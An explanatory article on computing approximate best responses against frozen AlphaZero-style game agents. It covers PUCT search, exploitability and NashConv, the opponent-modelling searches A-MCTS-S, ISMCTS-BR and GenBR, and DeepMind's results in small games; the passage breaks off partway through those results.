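# Search-based approximate best responses against AlphaZero-style game agents

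## What is a best response to a frozen game agent, and why can it only be approximated?

In game theory, a best response is a strategy with the highest possible expected result against one fixed opponent. It may do badly against other opponents. If someone always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is to always throw paper, even though that would lose every round to someone who always throws scissors.

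AlphaZero-style agents learned games such as chess and Go by playing against themselves and became stronger than any human. To look for a best response to one of them, researchers freeze the trained agent's weights and settings, then train a second agent only to beat it. The frozen agent is called the victim, and the second agent is called the exploiter. The exploiter plans by searching through possible continuations, and a model of the victim supplies the victim's replies during the search. The result is an approximate best response, because nobody can compute the exact one in games as large as chess or Go.

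Researchers approximate best responses because ordinary ratings describe average results. A program's rating depends on which opponents were in the pool, and wins don't always produce a consistent ranking. Timbers, Bard and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) that agent A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do against an opponent built to beat it.

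### How an AlphaZero-style agent picks a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It uses one neural network with two heads. Given a position, the policy head outputs a probability for each legal move, and the value head outputs a single number that predicts the result, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. An agent normally searches before it moves, but it can also play straight from the policy head without looking ahead, and a victim that does so is called a no-search victim.

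The search is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, which grows a tree of future positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing one move at every step, until it arrives at a position that is not in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, the position joins the tree, and the predicted result travels back up the path to update the averages there. For every move the program stores a few statistics, which *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a board-game agent of the same family, lists as the visit count N, the summed value W, the mean value Q = W/N and the policy head's probability P. At each step of the walk down, the program takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

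score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position and a is the move. Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, so it steers the search towards moves that have worked. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. It is larger for moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, grows slowly as the position collects visits, N(s), and shrinks as the move itself collects them, N(s, a). The constant c sets how much exploration counts.

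For example, suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits, so √N(s) is 10. Move A has 80 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.6, which gives it a bonus of about 0.07 and a score of 0.57. Move B has 4 visits, an average of 0.40 and a probability of 0.1, which gives it a bonus of 0.20 and a score of 0.60. The search therefore simulates B next. If B's average stays at 0.40, further visits shrink its bonus until A scores higher again.

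PUCT extends an older rule, UCB1, whose exploration bonus does not use a network's move probabilities and grows with √(log N) rather than √N. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) describes PUCT as the de facto standard and reports the general assumption that its inventors arrived at it by experiment, though a theoretical justification came later.

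PUCT also makes the search very selective. In the example, a move with a probability of one in a thousand would start with a bonus of 0.01 and might never receive a simulation. Before MCTS, game programs relied on minimax search. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that the reason for trying every move in minimax is that deep attacks may hide behind moves that look harmless. MCTS is less thorough by design, which makes it much stronger, but an exploiter can look for weaknesses in the moves it skips.

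Visits, the number of simulations a player runs per move, measure its search effort. AlphaZero used 800 in training. When the search ends, the program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts in training and takes the most visited move in match play. At the opponent's turns inside the tree, ordinary MCTS applies the same rule as at its own turns, with the values reversed. This treats the opponent as though it had the agent's own network, and an exploiter's search changes only this step.

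Training begins with random weights. The program plays both sides of each game, with search, and records the final result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pushes the predicted value v towards the actual result. The second pushes the policy head's probabilities p towards π, the search's visit distribution, and the last (with a different constant c) keeps the weights θ small. Search usually finds better moves than the policy head does alone, so training the network to copy the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours and 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

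All of those 44 million games came from one player playing itself. Timbers and colleagues stress in the 2022 paper that an opponent can use legal moves to reach positions unlike any from self-play, where the network's predictions may be badly wrong.

### Best response, exploitability and NashConv

To measure that weakness takes some notation. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' policies, meaning their complete rules for choosing moves, and u₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected result. Player 2's result is then u₂ = −u₁. A best response to π₂ is a policy b(π₂) that satisfies

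u₁(b(π₂), π₂) = max over all π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

Optimal play means something else. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives player 1 the same expected result, the value of the game, v₁, and an optimal policy guarantees its owner at least that much against any opponent whatever. The exploitability of player 2's policy is the amount a best response takes beyond this:

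exploitability of π₂ = u₁(b(π₂), π₂) − v₁

It is zero when π₂ is optimal and positive otherwise. One difficulty is that nobody knows the value of Go or chess, and Timbers and colleagues get around it by looking at both seats together. For a pair of policies, NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv = [u₁(b(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + [u₂(π₁, b(π₁)) − u₂(π₁, π₂)]

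The two subtracted terms add up to zero because one player's result is the negative of the other's. NashConv is therefore the sum of the two best responses' results, and the value of the game does not appear in it. The exploitability of the pair is half of NashConv. For a Go program that plays both colours, this is the average of the results a best response would earn against it as Black and as White.

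Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which beats rock (+0.5), ties with paper and loses to scissors (−0.25), for an average of +0.25 per round. If both players use this same policy, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. A player who throws all three with equal probability has exploitability zero, but wins nothing on average against the first player. Equilibrium play can leave a weak opponent's mistakes unpunished, so a match against an equilibrium player would not reveal how exploitable the weak player is.

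Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gives some reason to hope that self-play produces agents with low exploitability. But a real network has finite capacity and trains on a tiny fraction of possible positions, so the theorem does not apply to it, and only testing can show how exploitable it is.

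### Why freezing the victim helps, and why an exact answer is still out of reach

Freezing the victim turns a game for two into a problem for one. From the exploiter's side, the victim's reply becomes part of the surroundings, like the roll of a die with known odds. If V(s) is the best result the exploiter can expect from a position s where it is to move, then

V(s) = max over moves a of Σ over replies r of P(r | s, a) · V(position after a and r)

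where P(r | s, a) is the probability that the frozen victim answers a with r. In planning against an optimal opponent, the sum over replies would be a minimum, since that opponent picks whatever hurts most. Here it is a plain average with fixed weights. Problems of this form are what reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, exists to solve, and the optimal policy for this one is exactly a best response. The argument does need the victim to stay frozen. If the victim went on learning, the odds would drift while the exploiter was still adapting to them.

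In a small game, a computer can solve the equation exactly by working back from the final positions. The algorithm in *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) recursively visits every part of the game tree that the opponent's policy can lead to, finds the best action at each decision, passes its value upwards and stores results to avoid repeating work. Where this is possible, there is no reason to approximate. For Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives a time of 30 microseconds for the exact calculation and 150 seconds for the learned substitute, five million times as long.

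Calculating an exact best response becomes impractical as games get larger. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made the calculation feasible for this game with a parallel method that can often avoid visiting the whole tree, though the 2020 preprint still calls it only "(barely)" feasible. No-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. A machine that processed a billion decision points per second would need a little over a day for 10¹⁴ of them, but around 10¹⁶¹ seconds for Go. The calculation takes even longer against a neural victim, because each of its replies requires at least one pass through the network. At the 80,000 positions per second that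 AlphaZero searched in chess, even 10¹⁴ positions would take about 40 years.

Even if someone could compute the exact exploitability of a chess or Go agent, it would carry very little information. These games have no dice or hidden cards, so a victim that always gives the same reply in the same position will lose the same game every time it is repeated. The best response therefore needs only one winning line to get the maximum score. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this in the preprint with two chess players, a strong one that a single clever line would defeat and one that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. The measure is nearly, but not strictly, all-or-nothing, because draws add an intermediate value and a victim that chooses partly at random may lose to a given line only some of the time. Exploitability is much more informative in poker, where a flawed policy can lose a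 little money per hand or a lot.

A Go agent almost certainly has weaknesses, because optimal play is intractable in such a complex game, and Wang and colleagues take this as known for their victim. Nobody knew beforehand whether a training run of reasonable size could find one. An exact best response would not answer that question even if it could be computed, and the preprint proposes the difficulty of learning an exploit as a measure in its own right.

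### What an approximation proves

An approximate best response puts a learned policy in place of b(π₂). Call the learned policy ρ. Since b(π₂) is by definition the maximum over all policies, ρ included,

u₁(ρ, π₂) ≤ u₁(b(π₂), π₂)

The exploiter's score is therefore a lower bound on a perfect exploiter's score. Approximate NashConv, which uses learned responses in both seats, likewise cannot exceed the true NashConv, except through sampling error from the finite number of test games.

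The bound holds however the exploiter got its policy, provided that it follows the rules in the test games and plays the real victim there. A crude model of the victim during search, training that stopped early, or a network that is too small can lower the exploiter's score but cannot raise it above the true maximum. If an exploiter wins no games, that is only weak evidence that the victim is sound, because the exploiter may have trained badly.

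### Local best response, the ancestor from poker

Poker researchers were the first to need such a bound, and Lisý and Bowling provided one in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). Their method, local best response (LBR), involves no learning. It plays ordinary hands against the program under test, with the major advantage that it can look up how that program would act with any cards.

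In hold'em a player has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands. At the start of a deal, LBR treats every hand that contains neither of its own cards as equally likely for the opponent. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the opponent would have acted that way with it, then rescales the products to sum to one. This applies Bayes' rule exactly. If the opponent raises 90% of the time with one hand and 10% with another, and the two were equally likely before, a raise makes the first hand nine times as likely as the second.

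LBR then looks one action ahead. It assumes that after its own action both players will merely check or call until the cards go down, unless the opponent folds at once. Let w be its chance of winning such a showdown, which it computes by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards. Folding counts as zero. Calling is worth

w · pot − (1 − w) · (chips needed to call)

and a raise of size x is worth

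f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + x) − (1 − w′) · (chips needed to call + x)]

where f is the probability that the opponent folds to the raise and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that would not fold. LBR takes the action with the highest value. Since it plays legal poker and sees only its own cards, its winnings are a valid lower bound, and they were high enough to show that leading poker programs of the day lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand.

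LBR's value function is the hand-made assumption about checking and calling, and it is the method's weak point. LBR bets as soon as a bet looks good, without waiting for what later cards and actions might reveal. Against the program Slumbot, it won 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, and 3,763 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds. Removing options therefore raised its winnings about fivefold, which could not happen with a true best response because it could always decline the extra options. Against another program that used full information about the cards, a version of LBR with few bet sizes lost 536 thousandths per hand, while an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90, so LBR's result was a correct lower bound on the best response's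 winnings but too low to be useful.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) also object that other games have no obvious counterpart to "everyone checks and calls". They keep LBR's search, access to the opponent's policy and exact inference about hidden cards, which carry over well to other games. They replace the one-step look-ahead with MCTS, and the hand-made value function with a network that learns from games against the victim.

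### What the exploiter may do and know

During a game, an exploiter can only make legal moves. When Wang and colleagues attacked the open-source Go program KataGo, their exploiter could place a stone or pass like any other player, but it could not tamper with the victim's memory or alter the position in any other way.

Wang and colleagues assume the exploiter has gray-box access, meaning it can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot read the weights. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access, whether the program is commercial or open source. The exploiter therefore has an advantage over a tournament player facing a stranger, because it can practice against its actual opponent millions of times.

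In the 2022 paper by Timbers and colleagues, the search also queries the victim's policy, and the paper describes workarounds for when this is difficult. If the victim is slow to answer, one can train a second network to imitate it and query that instead. If the victim returns only a move and no probabilities, one can estimate them by querying it repeatedly and counting its moves, or again train an imitator. Either substitute may weaken the exploiter, but the lower bound still holds. In games with hidden cards, the exploiter needs the victim's probabilities for every hand the victim might hold, and the whole list must fit in memory. Two-card poker hands fit easily. Chess and Go don't have this requirement because both players see everything.

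## How does an exploiter search against a model of its victim?

An exploiter uses nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero and changes only how the search chooses the opponent's moves. The search picks a reply that the frozen victim is likely to play, even if it is a blunder, rather than the strongest reply.

The exploiter has to model only the victim. It has the complete rules of the game, so it can compute which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and who has won once the game is over.

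### A safe move or a trap

Suppose an exploiter can choose between two moves. The safe move wins 50% of the time. The other move sets a trap, to which the victim has two replies: a blunder that loses the game and a refutation that wins it. The victim's policy head gives the blunder a probability of 80%. A win for the exploiter counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

Ordinary MCTS assumes the opponent will pick the best reply. It tries both replies to the trap, finds the refutation and therefore gives that reply more and more simulations, so the trap's average value falls towards 0. The safe move is worth 0.5, so ordinary MCTS chooses it, which would be correct against a perfect opponent.

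A search against the victim model draws the reply at random, using the victim's own probabilities. About 80% of the simulations that enter the trap run into the blunder, and the average settles near

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The exploiter therefore sets the trap and wins 80% of these games instead of 50%. The calculation is the same sum over replies that defines a best response, except that the search estimates it by sampling.

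The search can find the trap even if the exploiter's policy head gives it a low probability. Suppose the policy head gives the safe move 0.9 and the trap 0.1, and the exploration constant is 1. After 100 simulations, the safe move has 90 visits and an average value of 0.50, and the trap has 10 visits and an average value of 0.80. Under PUCT, the safe move scores 0.50 + 0.9 × 10/91, or about 0.60, and the trap scores 0.80 + 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.89. If the averages hold steady, every further simulation up to the 600th goes to the trap, which finishes with 510 visits, or 85% of the total. Ordinary search, in which the trap's value is 0, would give it about four of the 600 visits.

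The trap helps the exploiter whenever the victim blunders more than half the time. Against a player who finds the refutation 70% of the time, the exploiter would win only 30% of games with it, but the search would still value it at 0.8 because it relies entirely on the model. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate the model must be and how many resources a better one would require.

Game programmers had this idea long before neural networks. A 1992 thesis by Jansen proposed "speculative play", where a program searches using a prediction of what a fallible opponent will do. According to *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011), Jansen showed that it could improve play against humans in endgames. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, generalised minimax to an arbitrary model of the opponent. Their model consists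 of the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's own model of the player, which can contain a further model, and so on. With models this general, the shortcuts that let minimax skip branches no longer work in every case. Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004) describe a related method, opponent-model search, whose original version made strong assumptions, including that the opponent uses minimax or something equivalent.

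A victim is much easier to model when it is a frozen neural network, because the exploiter can read off its move probabilities and doesn't need a theory of how it chooses moves.

### The equations of A-MCTS-S

Wang and colleagues call their search Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, and its basic version A-MCTS-S, where the last S stands for "sample". They define it as a change to ordinary MCTS, which they write as follows. Let x be a position in the tree and c a position one move further on. Each simulation walks from x to the c with

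- the highest V̄(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)), if the searching player is to move at x
- the lowest V̄(c) − α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)), if the opponent is to move at x

This is PUCT in different notation. S(x) is the number of tree positions at or below x and serves as the visit count. V̄(c) is the average of the value estimates at or below c, always from the searching player's point of view. p(c) is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to c, and α sets the amount of exploration. The opponent's line has a minimum and a minus sign because low values are good for the opponent.

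AlphaZero-style search uses the searching player's own network to model both players' moves, which makes sense in self-play. Wang and colleagues argue that when the victim is a different agent, it would be a mistake to predict its moves with the exploiter's policy head.

A-MCTS-S therefore drops the opponent's line. At a position x where the victim is to move, the search feeds x to the victim's network and draws the next move from the policy head:

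next position ~ πᵛ(x)

Here πᵛ is the victim's policy, and ~ means "drawn at random from". This step uses no minimum, exploration bonus or value estimate. If the victim's policy head gives a move a probability of 2%, about one in fifty simulations through that position will follow it, however good or bad the move is for the exploiter. This model is nearly exact for a victim that doesn't search, but it tends to underestimate one that searches before it moves. Other versions of A-MCTS try to correct this underestimate.

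The search also changes which positions count. Each position x in the tree gets a weight:

- w(x) = 1 if the exploiter is to move at x
- w(x) = 1 if the game is over at x
- w(x) = 0 if the victim is to move at x and the game is not over

The size and the average then become weighted versions of the old ones, where the sums run over every position y at or below x:

S(x) = Σ w(y)

V̄(x) = Σ w(y) · V̂(y) / S(x)

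V̂(y) is the exploiter's value estimate for y, or the true result if the game ends there. Suppose the exploiter considers a move after which the victim has two replies, and the search has visited each reply once. The value head gives 0.1 for the position right after the exploiter's move, and 0.9 and 0.3 for the positions after the replies. Ordinary MCTS would average all three values, which gives about 0.43. A-MCTS-S averages only the two values after the replies, which gives 0.6.

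Wang and colleagues do not explain the zero weight, but it fits how they train the exploiter. Its network learns only from positions where it is the exploiter's turn, so the value head's estimate for a position where the victim is to move, such as the 0.1 in the example, may be close to meaningless. Finished games keep their full weight whoever's turn it would have been, because the result comes from the rules rather than a network's estimate. They also count again each time a simulation reaches them. Otherwise, a forced win would add to the average only once, however often the search confirmed it.

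At the exploiter's own turns, the search uses the same PUCT formula, but with the weighted S and V̄ instead of the plain ones. An untried move has no average value, so KataGo's search, on which Wang and colleagues built theirs, starts it at the average of the position it is played from, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total probability that the policy head assigns to the moves already tried.

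When the simulations run out, the exploiter picks its real move at random with probabilities proportional to

S(c)^(1/τ)

for each position c one move from the current one. The constant τ is called the temperature. With τ = 1, a move with 85% of the count has an 85% chance, and as τ approaches zero the choice narrows to the move with the highest count.

The victim's part of the search can take more computation than the exploiter's. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the exploiter's network had 6 blocks of layers, while the strongest victim's had 40 wider blocks and needed about 48 times as much arithmetic per position. The program saves some of this computation by storing each network output, so the victim's network evaluates a position only once and later simulations through that position sample again from the stored probabilities.

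### ISMCTS-BR and hidden cards

In chess and Go, the search starts from a known position, but in poker the exploiter doesn't know the victim's cards, which the victim's policy depends on. ISMCTS-BR, the search Timbers and colleagues use in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore samples a new set of hidden cards for each simulation.

In game theory, a history is the complete record of a game so far, including every hidden card. An information state is what one player has seen of the game. It corresponds to all the histories that the player cannot tell apart. In hold'em, the exploiter's information state contains its own two cards, the shared cards on the table and all the bets, with one matching history for each hand the victim could hold.

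For a decision at information state s, each simulation goes like this:

1. Draw a history h from those that match s. In poker, this means dealing the victim a possible hand.
2. Play forward from h. At the exploiter's turns, choose the action with PUCT, using the statistics stored for the exploiter's information state.
3. At the victim's turns, look up what the victim's policy would do with the cards it holds in h, and take that action.
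4. Stop when the game ends or when the exploiter arrives at an information state that is not in the tree yet. If the game has ended, the simulation's value is the true result. Otherwise, add the new state to the tree and use the network's prediction.
5. Update the counts and averages along the path.

After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts for the exploiter's possible actions into proportions, which it uses to choose the real action and stores for training. In a game without hidden information, only one history matches s, so the first step involves no choice and the algorithm becomes MCTS with the victim's policy at the victim's turns.

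The tree stores statistics by information state because the exploiter has to choose the same action against all the hands it can't tell apart. Suppose calling is better against weak hands and folding is better against strong ones. If the tree kept separate statistics for each history, the search would learn to call against the weak hands and fold against the strong ones, and would value the position as though the exploiter could see the victim's cards. With shared statistics, simulations against both weak and strong hands count toward a single average value for calling.

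That average is correct only if each hand turns up in the simulations as often as it would in real games, given what the victim has done so far. Write d(h) for the probability of the deal in h, and r(h) for the probability that the victim would have taken all its past actions with the cards it holds in h. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h is

Pr(h | s) = d(h) · r(h) / Σ d(h′) · r(h′)

where the sum runs over all histories h′ that match s. The exploiter's own past actions do not appear in the formula. It would have acted the same way whichever of these hands the victim held, so the probabilities of its actions cancel out. The result is called the posterior distribution, or posterior for short.

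A search can choose the wrong action if it does not update the probabilities of the victim's possible hands after the victim acts. As in the example for local best response, suppose the victim is equally likely to be dealt a strong or a weak hand, and raises 90% of the time with the strong one and 10% with the weak one. After a raise, the exploiter can call, which wins 3 chips against the weak hand and loses 2 against the strong one, or fold, which loses nothing further. A search that deals the two hands equally often values the call at (3 − 2)/2 = +0.5 chips, so the exploiter calls. But the posterior probability of the strong hand is 90%, so the call is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5 chips, and the exploiter should fold. More simulations would not correct the error, because the estimate would converge to +0.5.

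ISMCTS-BR builds on an older algorithm, information set MCTS, which does not draw its histories from the posterior. Timbers and colleagues found that the older algorithm could exploit basic agents, but it does not converge to an exact best response however long it runs. They believed ISMCTS-BR was the first algorithm to combine information set MCTS with the exact posterior and PUCT.

Later decisions inside a simulation need no further correction, because for the rest of the simulation the victim's policy acts on the hand the search dealt it. If weak hands usually fold to the exploiter's raise, few simulations with weak hands will continue past that point, which is correct.

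The computation needed for an exact posterior depends on how many histories match s. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into listing every history in s and computing how likely the victim's actions were in each one. That is easy in hold'em, where an exploiter that has seen only its own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. If each player instead held thirteen cards from an ordinary deck, there would be about 8 billion, and the program would have to query the victim's policy for every one before running its first simulation.

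### Training by victim-play

The search needs a network to suggest the exploiter's moves and estimate the value of positions against this particular victim. The exploiter has to learn these values because an ordinary AlphaZero network's value head predicts results between two copies of AlphaZero.

Self-play training records every position in a game, whichever side is to move, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes. Wang and colleagues instead use what they call victim-play, in which the exploiter plays complete games against the frozen victim and the program records positions only from the exploiter's turns. If it trained on the victim's turns as well, the exploiter's policy head would learn to imitate the victim, which it is meant to beat.

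The exploiter plays these games against the real victim. When Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero agents at Go, the exploiter's search modelled the victim with the policy head alone, but the victim itself used its normal 800 simulations for each move on the board. An error in the victim model can therefore lead the exploiter to choose the wrong move, but it can't make the results it learns from inaccurate.

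Each record holds a position (or an information state), the search's visit proportions π and the final result z. Training reduces the same loss as AlphaZero's:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where p and v are the network's outputs and the sum runs over the legal moves a. Since z now comes from games against the victim and π from a search that contains the victim's replies, the same formula teaches the network something different.

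The trap shows how the terms work. The search gave 85% of its visits to the trap and 15% to the safe move, while the policy head had given them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the middle term is

−(0.85 × log 0.1 + 0.15 × log 0.9) ≈ 1.97

If training moves the policy head's output to 85% and 15%, the term falls to about 0.42, its minimum for this target. The next search then starts with a high prior on the trap and needs fewer simulations to confirm it.

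The value head's squared error is smallest on average when its output v equals the mean result. An exploiter that always sets the trap wins 80% of the games and loses 20%, so v moves towards 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An ordinary AlphaZero network would rate the same position at 0, because the safe move wins half the time and the trap fails against good play. Once the value head has learned the higher value, a search that starts several moves earlier can steer towards the position without looking far enough ahead to reach the trap. The exploiter can build up long plans by repeating this process from progressively earlier positions.

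In games with hidden cards, the network's only input is the exploiter's information state, so its prediction is an average over the hands the victim might hold. The exploiter needs this average because it must act without knowing the victim's hand.

Victim-play also needs variety, because if the victim always gives the same reply in the same position and the exploiter always picks its top-ranked move, they will play the same game over and over. AlphaZero training adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each search, and Timbers and colleagues kept AlphaZero's set-up except where they say otherwise.

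A new exploiter loses nearly every game against a strong victim, so the game outcome z hardly varies and the value head has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues got some help from KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict things like who will own each point on the board, and it can learn this even from lost games. The choice of starting weights and a curriculum of weaker victims also address this problem.

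Playing the games takes most of the computation. Timbers and colleagues used roughly 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to play and only 4 older TPU v2 chips to adjust the network. They trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth of AlphaZero's 800,000, with 2,048 positions in each step, or about 205 million positions in all. Wang and colleagues also found that generating games took the most computation. Their exploiter ran 600 simulations per move, and their program used each record at most four times before waiting for new games.

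### When there are too many hidden states to list

Timbers and colleagues said the main limitation of ISMCTS-BR is that it needs an exact posterior. Generative Best Response (GenBR), a method by Li and colleagues, replaces the posterior with a neural network that learns to produce plausible hidden states. A version of their work appeared at IJCAI as *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025).

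GenBR adds a generative network g and keeps the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged. At the start of each simulation, the program feeds g the exploiter's information state s and draws a history from its output, g(h | s), so it no longer has to list the possible histories or work out their probabilities. The exploiter still plays games against fixed opponents, searches with PUCT at its own turns, and learns from visit counts and results.

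The games themselves supply the training data for g. The program deals the hidden cards, so it has access to the true history, which the exploiter can't see. Each time the exploiter has to move, the program saves the pair (s, h), and it trains g to reduce −log g(h | s), which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the true history. The victim's real decisions determine which games pass through s, so each hidden state occurs in those games with its posterior probability. The loss is lowest when g reproduces those frequencies, so the network can learn the posterior without the program ever applying Bayes' rule.

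Old data also stay valid as the exploiter improves, because the exploiter's own action probabilities cancel out of the posterior. A pair from early in training therefore follows the same distribution as a later pair with the same s. In a large game, however, the same s rarely comes up twice, so the quality of g's output depends on how well g generalises from similar situations.

Li and colleagues designed GenBR for a wider task than exploiting one victim. They wanted agents that negotiate well with unfamiliar partners, and they trained each new policy against a pool of earlier ones. The search therefore has to guess the opponent's policy as well as the hidden state. It uses the identity

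Pr(h, π | s) = Pr(h | s) · Pr(π | h)

in which π is now one of the opponent policies in the pool. The generative network supplies the first factor. Bayes' rule supplies the second exactly, since the program can check how likely each policy was to produce the actions in h. With a single frozen victim, the second factor is always 1 and this step disappears.

They tested the method on Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and basketballs). Each player has private values for the items that make the whole pool worth 10 points. The players take turns making offers, up to ten in total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The hidden state is the other player's values. For each type of item, the generative network outputs a separate probability distribution over values from 0 to 10. Values drawn this way may not make the pool worth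 10 points, so the program replaces them with the nearest combination that does.

Li and colleagues compared several ways to fill in the hidden values. One version of the search used the exact posterior, and another was given the true values. A third chose among all legal sets of values with equal probability. Two deliberately bad versions always used the same entry from a database, and one version used the learned network. They also trained an exploiter without search, using DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The opponents were a random player, a DQN agent trained against the random player, and a DQN agent trained in self-play. All results are averages over 30 training runs.

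The searches that used the exact posterior or the true hidden values worked best. The search with the learned network began at about the level of the one that assumed equal probabilities, then caught up with the ideal versions as it collected data. Against the two weaker opponents, the exploiter without search needed many more games to reach the level of the search methods. Against the self-play agent, it had not reached even the equal-probability version after 20,000 games. Search therefore helped even when its beliefs about the hidden values were poor, and it helped more when they were good.

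Li and colleagues estimate that the first player in Deal or No Deal has about 1.3 × 10¹³ information states, but nearly all of that number comes from the possible sequences of offers. Each player has only 142 possible sets of private values, so the researchers could compute the exact posterior for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a learned generator can match exact sampling where both are possible. It does not test the generator on billions of hidden states, where it would be most useful and where there would be no exact posterior to check it against.

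## What did DeepMind's experiments find in small games, chess and Go?

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested their exploiter on opponents ranging from a player that moves at random to AlphaZero agents with full search. They reported the results in two versions of *Approximate Exploitability*, which overlap little. The 2020 preprint contains an early exploit of a Go agent and their only experiment against a trained chess agent. The version published in 2022 omits both and adds many more small games, a test against a strong poker program, and results against two other Go agents.

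### Small games with a known answer

In games small enough to compute NashConv exactly, dividing the exploiter's approximate NashConv by the exact value gives the share of the possible winnings that the exploiter found. A share of 100% would mean it had learned a perfect best response in both seats.

The preprint uses two such games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Leduc poker has six cards in three ranks. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card, and there are two rounds of betting. Liar's Dice is a bluffing game in which players bid on dice they can only partly see. Against an opponent who acts at random, the exploiter found 85.9% of the possible winnings in Leduc poker and 94.2% in Liar's Dice. When Timbers and colleagues replaced its neural network with a table that had a separate entry for each information state, the shares rose to 99.6% and 97.4%. In Leduc poker, then, the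 search was nearly exact, and most of the missing winnings came from errors in the network. When they varied the exploiter's settings one at a time, the number of simulations per move had a "massive impact", while the network's architecture hardly mattered.

DeepMind then tested an opponent trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method without search. In Leduc poker its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the random player's 4.74, so training had not made it harder to exploit. An ordinary match would not have shown this. The A2C agent lost 0.72 chips per hand to a nearly optimal player, only 30% of the 2.39 (half its NashConv) that a best response would have won. The exploiter won 93% of that amount.

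The nearly optimal player came from CFR+, an algorithm that plays a game against itself and learns from regret. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, describe the method. On each pass t through the game, CFR+ calculates a regret rₜ(a) for every action a, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current policy earns on average. It adds the regret to a running total that can never fall below zero:

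Qₜ(a) = max(0, Qₜ₋₁(a) + rₜ(a))

On the next pass, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals. For example, if raising is worth 3 chips and calling is worth 1, a policy that does each half the time earns 2 on average. Raising then has a regret of +1 and calling has a regret of −1. Starting from zero, the totals become 1 and 0, so the program always raises on the next pass. Over many passes, the average of these policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

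The most demanding small-game test in the 2022 paper also used CFR+. Timbers and colleagues stopped it after 10 passes, which gave them opponents that react to the state of the game but still have weaknesses. They used two families of games, Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for a series of prizes and learn only who won each bid. In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive, Mr. X, across a map of London, which the researchers cut down to four small maps so that they could calculate exact answers.

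| Game | Share found against a random player | Share found against CFR+ after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, War Museum | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double | 99% | 97.6% |

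In five of the seven games, the exploiter found a larger share of the opponent's exploitability against CFR+ than against the random player. The percentages become less useful as the opponent approaches optimal play, because the same shortfall is a larger percentage of a smaller exploitability. For example, a shortfall of 0.01 is 1% of an exploitability of 1 but 10% of an exploitability of 0.1.

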